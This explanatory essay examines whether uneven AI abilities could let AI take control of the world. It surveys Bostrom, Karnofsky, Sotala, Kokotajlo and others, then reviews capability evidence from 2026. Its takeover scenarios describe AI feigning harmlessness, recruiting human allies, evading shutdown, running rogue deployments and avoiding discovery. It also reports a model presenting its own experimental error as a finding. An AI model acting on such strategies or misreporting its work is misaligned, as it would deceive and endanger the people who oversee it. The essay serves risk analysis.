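*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book, lists six "superpowers" that would be particularly useful to an AI trying to take control of the world:

| Superpower | What the AI could use it for |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
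| Social manipulation | Winning support and escaping human control |
| Hacking | Stealing computers, money and infrastructure |
| Technology research | Building weapons and surveillance systems |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An AI that could hack better than any living person, but not better than all the world's security engineers working together with their tools, would not qualify. An AI that could out-plan all of humanity would already be close to taking control, so it is easy to believe that an AI with several superpowers would succeed. It is harder to see how an AI would acquire those superpowers.

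Bostrom argues that one skill can produce the others. An AI that was very good at AI research could give itself the social skills it lacked. In his scenario, researchers build an AI that helps more and more with improving itself, until it does most of that work. It then acquires whichever superpowers it lacks, makes a long-term plan while pretending to be harmless, and finally acts in the open, perhaps by killing people to remove the opposition. If he is right, pointing out an AI's weaknesses is not very reassuring, because they might not last.

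The scenario requires each improvement to make the next one easier, or at least not much harder. Suppose the first round of self-improvement adds one unit of ability, and each later round adds *k* times as much as the round before. If *k* is less than 1, the total gain can never exceed

1/(1 − *k*).

With *k* at 0.5, the AI gains at most two units, and with *k* at 0.9 it gains at most ten. If *k* is 1 or more, the gains continue until something else runs out. Carlsmith observes that such feedback loops can fade out, so anyone who expects an explosion has to justify it. In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman give one reason the loop might stall. If AI improves mainly because companies use more computing power, an AI can't get very far by rewriting its own software and would have to obtain more computers.

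The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who disputes Bostrom's claim that humans became dominant through a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity. Davis says a much larger increase came before humans appeared and brought no such power. He suggests that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse, in which case an AI could improve itself a great deal without gaining much control over anyone.

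Bostrom also argues that an AI with only a few narrow strengths could eventually take over much of the accessible universe. He assumes a patient, well-coordinated agent with no opponents, and by that standard human intelligence is already sufficient. His claim is about what an AI could do after defeating humanity, so it doesn't show that partial superiority is enough to defeat humanity in the first place.

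### Better than the best humans at some things

Carlsmith sets a lower bar for AI's abilities than Bostrom does. He requires that it outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power. The AI can be many smaller systems, as long as together they can do these tasks with almost no human help. It must also make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand what gaining power over people would let it do.

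He doesn't claim that such a system could take over. He meant the condition to be closer to necessary than sufficient, and doubts that any threshold is both. A system that beats the best individual scientists or strategists may still not beat large organisations with the best available technology, including AI systems that do what their owners want. A skilled hacker also has to get past the defences of the time, which may have improved as quickly as the hacker. The tasks that bring power can also change as technology and society do.

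Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects of AI depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, so intelligence is the wrong thing to focus on. They argue that people have gained most of their power through technology, without any change in their brains. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes a similar objection, that power takes many forms and it isn't clear that being more competent would eventually beat all the others. For example, a brilliant adviser may have no money, votes or soldiers.

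This distinction is important, but Carlsmith can accept it, because he is asking which abilities *lead* to power. Someone with a great talent for business, for example, may start with no money and still end up rich. Carlsmith disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how easily an AI could turn ability into power when the people who hold power don't want to give it up. Narayanan and Kapoor's view suggests that one practical response is to limit what AI systems control, however clever they are.

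AI Impacts also asks why the argument about competent agents wouldn't apply to corporations. A large company can do far more than any one person, yet companies have not taken control from humanity. Carlsmith replies that companies are made of people, so human abilities limit what they can do and human values guide them in important ways. Neither would have to be true of a company staffed entirely by AI.

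### Enough for a catastrophe

In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Kaj Sotala (2018) considers an AI that has only the mental abilities needed to take over the world. It wouldn't count as superintelligent, because it would be worse than people at many things, but it would be just as dangerous as a superintelligent one. Sotala calls these abilities "crucial capabilities" and concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, but expects that there are others.

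How good an AI would have to be at any of these depends on the defences it faces. Starting a disastrous epidemic, for example, takes more skill in a world that can detect and treat new diseases quickly. Sotala also points out that great harm doesn't always require unusual intelligence, since a person with authority over a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war. The danger then comes from the person's position, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on who controls what.

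Sotala then distinguishes two sizes of advantage. Bostrom uses *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead that would let an AI dominate the entire world. Sotala adds a *major strategic advantage*, which is large enough to threaten human society with catastrophe. He defines a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being across the world, with at least ten million deaths. An AI with a major but not decisive advantage might kill hundreds of millions of people in a failed takeover.

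It may seem odd that an AI would attempt a takeover it was likely to lose. Sotala's explanation is that it might have rivals. Suppose an AI has a 10 percent chance of success if it acts today and a 60 percent chance if it prepares for another year. But there is a 90 percent chance that another AI will act during that year and ruin its plans. Its chance of success if it waits is

0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, or 6 percent.

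The AI therefore does better by acting today, even though it will probably fail. An AI might also want much less than the whole world, such as enough independence to protect itself from more powerful AIs. If so, people could face dangerous attempts from systems that are nowhere near able to control them. People would also learn about the danger from such attempts, if the first ones were small enough to survive.

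### Winning by numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people, because there could be so many of them. He imagines systems that can do roughly any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer, and do it about as well. By defeat, he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone.

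His argument starts from the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Once the training is finished, the owner can use the same computers to run copies. The number of copies that can run for a year is

computing power used in training ÷ computing power needed to run one copy for a year.

Karnofsky uses estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that the first human-level AI system could run as several hundred million copies. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves. The estimate assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would be only tens of millions.

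Several hundred million copies would be only 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. Their number would have to double three to five times to match that population. Karnofsky expects this to happen, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each one.

Karnofsky thinks the AIs could prevent people from switching off the servers by recruiting human allies, who would rent property and computers for them, or by appearing to carry on with their normal work. He expects some warning signs, but notes that revolutions also have warning signs and can still break out quickly once people see a chance of winning. Ownership of AI by many companies and governments doesn't reassure him either, because if the AIs work together, the outcome depends on their numbers and resources compared with those of humans.

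Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that AIs everywhere coordinate against humanity. This is a reasonable way to find out whether they could win, but it removes one of the main obstacles. If half of the copies stayed loyal, people would have hundreds of millions of skilled defenders. But copies of one system are likely to have similar aims, so they might be less likely than a human army to split into opposing sides.

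Karnofsky's scenario shows that no single AI has to be powerful enough to rule the world. Carlsmith makes the same point with chimpanzees, which have little power compared with humans even though no human or institution controls the whole planet.

### How strengths and weaknesses combine

Even if everyone agreed about which abilities matter, they could disagree about how to combine them. Suppose an AI and the humans opposing it have these invented scores out of ten:

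| | Research | Persuasion | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Humans | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Which side wins depends on the kind of contest. If success requires every ability, each side is only as strong as its weakest one, so the AI loses by 1 to 5. An army with excellent generals but no food has this problem. The AI wins by 9 to 8 if one outstanding ability is enough, because each side is then as strong as its best one. A new weapon that nobody can defend against might be enough. In some contests, the two sides need different things to win. A hacker needs only one way into a system, while the defenders have to protect all of them, so the hacker's best ability may be up against the defenders' worst.

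Sceptics often seem to have the first kind of contest in mind when they say that AI can't do physical work, and people who worry about a single superpower seem to have the second in mind. Both groups treat the scores as fixed, but an AI might be able to pay people to do what it can't. Carlsmith lists payment, promises, persuasion and threats among the ways an AI might obtain human labour. If hired workers raised the AI's score for physical work from 1 to 6, its weakest score would be 6. It would then beat the humans by 6 to 5 even in a contest that required every ability, without having to match their 8 for physical work.

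Hiring people carries a risk that the scores don't measure, because workers can refuse, ask questions or tell the police. Carlsmith notes that some projects also need infrastructure that is hard to hide. He expects an AI to find automated factories and vehicles easier to control than ones that need human workers, so the risk from hiring people could matter less as automation spreads.

Humans can also acquire abilities they lack by using AI, and an advantage is worth little in a conflict if the other side can acquire it. Barak and Edelman argue that the relevant contest is between AI that pursues its own long-term goals and humans helped by AI with only short-term goals, such as writing a piece of software. If this help raised the humans' research score from 5 to 9, the AI with long-term goals would no longer have the highest single score.

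The scores also leave no room for luck. Economists often describe contests with a formula that does. If the AI's overall strength is *a* and the humans' is *h*, the AI's chance of winning is

*p* = *a*^*r*/(*a*^*r* + *h*^*r*).

The number *r* measures how strongly an advantage affects the result. When *r* is 0, each side has an even chance regardless of strength. When *r* is very large, the stronger side almost always wins. If the AI is twice as strong as the humans, it wins 67 percent of the time when *r* is 1, 80 percent when *r* is 2, and 97 percent when *r* is 5.

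Nobody has measured *r* for a conflict between humans and AI, and there is no agreed way to measure *a* or *h*. The value of *r* probably differs between activities. In chess, a modest difference in skill decides most games, while in politics a clever plan can fail because of a scandal or a storm. So two people could agree on how capable an AI was and still disagree about whether it could take control.

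### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Ngo gives the example of a lone modern human in the Stone Age, who would probably fail to conquer it despite having a large advantage. However much that person knew, they would have nobody to help them and none of the tools or factories that modern technology depends on.

This is a good reason to doubt that knowledge or intelligence brings power by itself. But an AI that could copy itself would not be alone, and it would begin in a world full of computers and factories. A small expedition with a moderate advantage may be a better comparison, and there are historical examples of those. Daniel Kokotajlo, who stresses that he isn't a historian, examined three from the early sixteenth century:

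| | Own force at first | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | The Aztec Empire, with several million people | Took the capital in 1521, two years after landing |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers | The Inca Empire, which was much bigger | Captured the emperor soon after arriving in 1532, but Spanish control was not complete until 1572 |
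| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 soldiers | Important ports around the Indian Ocean | Carried out a plan from 1506 by 1513 |

Cortés relied on local allies, not just his 500 men, to defeat the Aztecs. On the way to their capital, Tenochtitlán, he made allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace, then left to fight a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him, and added the survivors to his army. After an uprising drove him out of the city with heavy losses, he returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, and took it. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

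Pizarro arrived in the Inca Empire during an epidemic and at the end of a civil war. He told the emperor he came in peace, then ambushed him and ruled through him for months before murdering him. Some Inca generals then helped Pizarro take the capital. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet emperor, later rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake the capital.

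Kokotajlo thinks the invaders' technology helped, but that it wasn't good enough to explain these results. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, the account of a later talk, he says that their guns took two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. Some of Afonso's opponents had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo also doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He guesses that the invaders' other advantage was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports along the African coast for about a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

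Several readers objected that European diseases were the main reason the Spanish won. Kokotajlo replies that Cortés had already taken the emperor hostage and been driven out of the city before smallpox became important, and that smallpox killed his allies as well as his enemies. Kokotajlo is right about the timing, but his reply doesn't show that smallpox made little difference to the final siege. Disease may have helped Pizarro even more, since historians commonly think that an epidemic killed the previous Inca emperor and led to the civil war between his sons. Disease also helped the Spanish keep what they had taken, because it left far fewer people to resist them.

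Afonso's campaign is the best evidence against the idea that disease alone explains these conquests, because neither plague nor civil war played a part in it. But his campaign also resembles taking control of a whole society less than the others do, because he wanted to hold ports, not rule empires. Portugal's better ships also let him choose where to attack.

In the talk, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle. To see how much difference this could make under the contest formula, suppose an invader of strength 2 faces ten rivals of strength 1 each.

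| The invader's chance of defeating all ten | *r* = 1 | *r* = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| It fights them all at once | 17% | 0.03% |
| It fights them one at a time, and nobody joins it | 2% | 74% |
| It fights them one at a time, and each loser joins it | 17% | 96% |

When an advantage has a strong effect on each battle, an invader that would almost certainly lose to its rivals together will probably win by fighting them separately. When *r* is 1, fighting them separately doesn't improve its chances, even if every defeated rival joins it. The calculation also assumes that the invader loses no strength in its victories and that the remaining rivals don't unite against it. If just four of them united before being defeated, the invader's chance of beating them would be about 3 percent when *r* is 5.

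Kokotajlo uses these cases to reject the idea that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined. He is right that a small force can win without that much power if its opponents are divided. The cases also suggest that a force can win despite large gaps in its abilities, since Cortés knew very little about Mexico when he landed and did not speak its languages. Kokotajlo imagines a similar conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge. One of Sotala's scenarios involves no fighting. A company's AI officially only gives advice, but it has always been right before, and no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

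The cases are less useful for judging how likely such takeovers are. Kokotajlo denies that he picked only successes, on the grounds that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas. Asked about failures, he mentions perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions that wandered around, found little and starved. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, later took about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them survived. Florida had no emperor to kidnap or single government to take over. A centralised society may be easier to conquer than a scattered one, which is a concern for a world that depends on a few large computer networks.

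Weaker societies can also learn from stronger ones. Japan could not defeat the Western navies it faced in the 1850s, but it copied their technology and never became a colony. The Aztecs and Incas had little time to do this and no warning of what the Spanish intended. One of Kokotajlo's readers asks why small, well-organised groups don't take over weak countries more often today, and suggests that other countries might punish them. The threat of punishment could also deter an AI, but only while those countries were still strong enough to carry it out.

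### Does cleverness bring power?

In his essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, Chollet observes that most very clever people don't have much power. He thinks intelligence can't grow in isolation like "a brain in jar", because what a mind can achieve depends on its situation. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky says no major writer on the subject claims otherwise. But he thinks large differences in mental ability go with large differences in control over the environment, whatever is true of small ones.

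Yudkowsky illustrates this with an air conditioner. A person in 1517 who saw the design would not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects the temperature of a gas. A much more capable AI might likewise use methods that people could not recognise in advance. This is possible, but it would be hard to test, and the example doesn't show that any such method of taking control exists. It also partly supports Chollet, because a traveller who took only the design back to 1517 would have had great trouble building an air conditioner.

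Barak and Edelman argue that societies don't choose the most intelligent people as leaders, so there is no reason to expect the most intelligent machines to lead either. They cite a study of Swedish men that compared army entrance test results with later careers. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees 0.85, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Yet those chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors.

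The same data give some support to the opposite view. All of these groups scored above average, and chief executives' scores rose with company size, from 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest. The figures also reflect which careers people choose, and a clever person who becomes a doctor may never have tried to run a country. And because the groups differ by less than one standard deviation, they are weak evidence about a machine much further ahead of everyone.

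Barak and Edelman's main argument is that planning far ahead has diminishing returns. The world is chaotic, so small errors in a forecast grow until the forecast is useless. Suppose the error doubles every month. Halving the initial error then lets a planner see one month further ahead, and cutting it to a thousandth lets them see only about ten months further, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. The real rate of growth is unknown and must vary from one subject to another, but wherever errors grow like this, even an enormous gain in accuracy produces only a modest gain in foresight. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to be better as an engineer than as a chief executive.

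This argument is strong against an AI that wins by following a plan nobody else can understand, as a chess program might, but much weaker against one that improvises. Cortés could not have predicted that his own governor would send an army after him, but he turned it to his advantage. A system slightly better than its opponents at each short-term decision might gain a lot over time without seeing further ahead than they did. Several of Bostrom's superpowers, including hacking and technology research, are also short-term skills by Barak and Edelman's own account.

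They are also sceptical about persuasion, writing that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows that greater intelligence only helps so much. But someone seeking power doesn't have to persuade the most stubborn person. Cortés found people who already wanted to fight the Aztecs and offered to help, rather than persuading the Aztecs' loyal subjects to change sides. An AI in contact with millions of people could look for the few who would accept its money or who shared its enemies.

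Barak and Edelman also use the theory of computing to suggest that humans have already crossed the only threshold that matters. Very simple computers can do only some kinds of calculation, but once a design passes a threshold, it can do any calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. In their view, language, writing and the internet did something similar for groups of human minds. But two computers that can do the same calculations can still differ enormously in speed, and in a conflict, the slower one's answer may come too late to be useful.

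Barak and Edelman compare a company that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers with one that consists entirely of AI. They think the all-AI company would have no large advantage, because both could use the same short-term systems and an AI chief executive would not be much better than a human at long-term strategy. They add that systems built only for short-term tasks can't have long-term goals such as taking over the world. Their conclusion depends on people being able to get most of the benefits of AI from these systems. In Karnofsky's scenario they can't, and many of the human chief executive's AI engineers are secretly working for the all-AI company.

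## Do the uneven abilities of today's AI amount to a decisive advantage?

No AI system had a decisive advantage over humanity in December 2026, though several could beat leading experts at difficult mental work. If the only reason AI has not taken control is that it is still bad at a few important things, people are safe only until it improves at them.

The strongest public systems include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both are large language models, which companies train first to predict text and then to carry out tasks such as proving theorems or writing software.

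### Where AI matches or beats experts

Mathematics is the clearest case, because other people or a computer can check a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly after a single prompt, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It solved or made progress on about 9 percent of them, but no human mathematician could have attempted so many.

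*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions. The model can't have memorised unpublished answers, so this is strong evidence of skill at calculation. It is weaker evidence of skill at choosing what to calculate, because people had already done that.

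Cryptanalysis, the study of breaking codes, is closer to the abilities that would matter in a conflict, since codes protect bank accounts and software updates. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a way to halve HAWK's effective key strength. Each extra bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, would cut the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64. The model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, before anyone had used it to protect real systems.

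For software, the best-known measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the length of task, in human time, that it has a 50 percent chance of completing. A model with a horizon of 27 hours may finish a 27-hour task much sooner than a person would.

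METR's method assumes that the chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the model's horizon, the chance of success is

1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *b* measures how sharply success falls off. With *h* at 27 hours and an invented *b* of 1, the model would succeed at 96 percent of one-hour tasks but only 20 percent of 108-hour tasks. Someone who wanted it to succeed 80 percent of the time could give it tasks of only about seven hours.

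The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

### Where it still falls short

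METR also set tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The staff design tests for a living, so their standard may have been high, but a model would have to meet it to take over their research.

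Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own employees' work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Graders judge the results as they would an employee's, and a score of 100 percent means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each scored 65 percent. The models may have met the easier requirements, so the score doesn't mean they were two-thirds of the way to doing the job. A human who submitted the same work would have had to revise it.

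GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A careful researcher might also have set the limit too low, but would probably have noticed the mistake on seeing so many blanks.

Newer models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six of them in November, and none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

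Models also guess when they don't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and measures, among the questions a model doesn't get right, how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting ignorance. In autumn 2026, the rate was 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A model that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 20 has a rate of 60 percent, though it has misled the user on only 12 of the 100 questions. The large differences between models suggest that this weakness is avoidable.

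Physical work is harder to compare, because language models have no bodies and need people or machines to act for them. Driverless cars show that physical skill can be uneven even within one job. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, 2026). Yet in November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

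### Ten human abilities

These tests cover different kinds of work, so they don't give a complete profile of AI's abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) attempts one. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores AI on ten abilities drawn from a psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth ten points. It leaves out physical skills because the aim is to measure cognitive ability.

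| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in just over two years, but four abilities improved by only one point or not at all. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories because it could not keep learning from experience the way a new employee does. Users can partly work around this by giving a model long records of its earlier work to reread. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such workarounds can make a system look more capable than it is.

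GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and later systems are much stronger, so the total is out of date. Even when it was new, it was a doubtful guide to danger. Weighting ten abilities equally suits a comparison with an educated adult, but a contest for control might depend on one ability or on the weakest of several. GPT-5's total put it more than halfway to AGI even though it scored zero on its weakest ability. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI separately from AI that could engineer a pandemic, attack power grids or keep itself running by acquiring resources and defending itself. A system might do one of these things with a total far below 100.

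### Jagged intelligence

Researchers call this uneven pattern *jagged intelligence*, a term the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026). When a person is good at one thing, we can usually guess that they are good at similar things, but we can't assume this about AI. Mitchell gives the example of an arithmetic problem about picking kiwis, which mentions that five of them were a bit small. The size doesn't affect the count, but researchers at Apple found that models did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant details like this. To Mitchell, such errors show that any understanding of the world these systems have is unlike ours.

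Mitchell warns that a high score on a *benchmark*, a standard set of questions that companies use to compare models, may be misleading. The questions may have been in the training data, or the system may have got the right answers for the wrong reasons. One network seemed good at recognising skin cancer, but it had partly learned to detect rulers, which doctors often place beside suspicious moles in photographs. She adds that a job is more than a collection of tasks, since someone has to see how the tasks fit together and adapt when circumstances change.

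Memorisation doesn't explain the best results of 2026. Nobody had published an attack like the one on HAWK for a model to copy, and a solution to an open problem can't be in the training data. The kiwi problems, meanwhile, come from tests of older models. But Epoch's results support her point about jobs. GPT-6 Astra could do calculations that would take a physicist a day, yet it misread a simple fault in its own experiment.

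Mitchell thinks AI may be better understood as a technology like writing or the printing press than as an individual mind. If so, comparing it to a rival species would be misleading, but uneven abilities alone don't support this view. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence" is also uneven, and they warn against assuming from its odd mistakes that it is weak. The business professor Ethan Mollick takes a third view, calling Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

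Different models are also weak at different tasks. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one index, with separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics, a record at the time, but 164 for software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including cybersecurity, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. Several models working together could therefore have fewer gaps than any one of them, but they would still have the weaknesses they share, such as poor judgement in open-ended research.

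### Why hasn't AI taken control already?

AI systems already surpass experts in several fields but do not dominate humans, so being better at some things is not enough for dominance. But AI may not have to match humans at everything first. Humans came to dominate gorillas without ever becoming as strong, and an AI that still guessed at trivia or couldn't load a dishwasher might have all the abilities it needed to dominate humans.

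The fact that AI hasn't taken control also doesn't prove that it can't. A system might be able to take control but have no aim that would lead it to try, or its owners' safeguards might prevent it. Good aims and strong safeguards could keep protecting people as AI improves, but people would lose any protection that depended on AI being too weak to take control.

Some of the best evidence comes from METR's review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026, including one it used only internally. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models to be low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of its safeguards or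 its efforts to give the models good aims.

They were much less satisfied with the reasoning. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

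This is one group's judgement about one company. It means that METR would not have relied on the models' aims or on the safeguards if the models had been more capable, not that the models were misaligned. Whether the low risk is reassuring therefore depends on which capabilities the models lacked.

### The gaps that matter

AI's inability to do physical work probably matters less than it seems, because an AI could pay people or use existing machines. Guessing at obscure facts is a modest handicap for a system that can look them up. The more important gaps are in carrying out long projects without help, judging what is worth doing, and avoiding discovery.

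METR (2026) found the first two of these gaps when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release in June. The model solved some tasks that no earlier public model had solved. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in open-ended research it chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks.

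A simple calculation shows why long projects are so much harder. Suppose a project consists of ten tasks in a row, and an AI has a 50 percent chance at each. Its chance of completing all ten is

0.5^10, or about 0.1 percent.

Now suppose it can tell when it has failed and can try each task up to four times. If the attempts are independent, its chance at each task rises to 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94 percent, and its chance of finishing the project rises to 52 percent. The whole improvement comes from noticing its mistakes and trying again, which is why GPT-6 Astra's misreading of its failed experiment is more important than it looks. An AI trying to take control would have fewer chances to retry, since people might shut it down after the first failure.

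Avoiding discovery is harder to measure. Anthropic argues that its models pose a low risk partly because they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", which would help them to act without people noticing. The company acknowledges in its report's limitations that it could be wrong about this. According to URIBurner (2026), in an automated summary of an earlier METR study, the agents of February and March 2026 could plausibly have started a small *rogue deployment*, meaning copies running without their owners' permission, but could not have made it very robust. Such a deployment would be far from control over humanity, but an AI's ability to survive people's attempts to stop it matters more for dominance than its score in mathematics.

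### How fast are the gaps closing?

Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons now double about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). At the faster rate, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to 160 hours, a working month, in about nine months. At the older rate, this would take about eighteen months.

These dates depend on the trend continuing, and forecasters have had trouble predicting it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that the forecast already looked much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the two are not strictly comparable.

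The length of a horizon is uncertain too. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. A plausible systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours might really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If growth continues at this rate, a 2.3-fold error would shift the date of a month-long horizon by only about four months.

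A more basic difficulty is that a doubling may not always represent the same gain in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A higher score usually shows that one model is better than another, but not how much better. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in METR's data, tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

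METR's main tasks are also tidier than real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's. If that ratio stayed the same, horizons on real work would trail METR's by about five doublings, or a year and a half at the current rate. Naam finds that the ratio is growing, which would make the delay longer. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job, but it still shows AI improving at real work.

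Progress in judgement is the hardest to predict, because companies can't easily train a model on something they can't easily score. Epoch's results suggest that judgement is improving. The best average score was 65 percent in October and 82 percent in November, though the models differed and the tasks may have too. Epoch has already dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test, because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably in one try.

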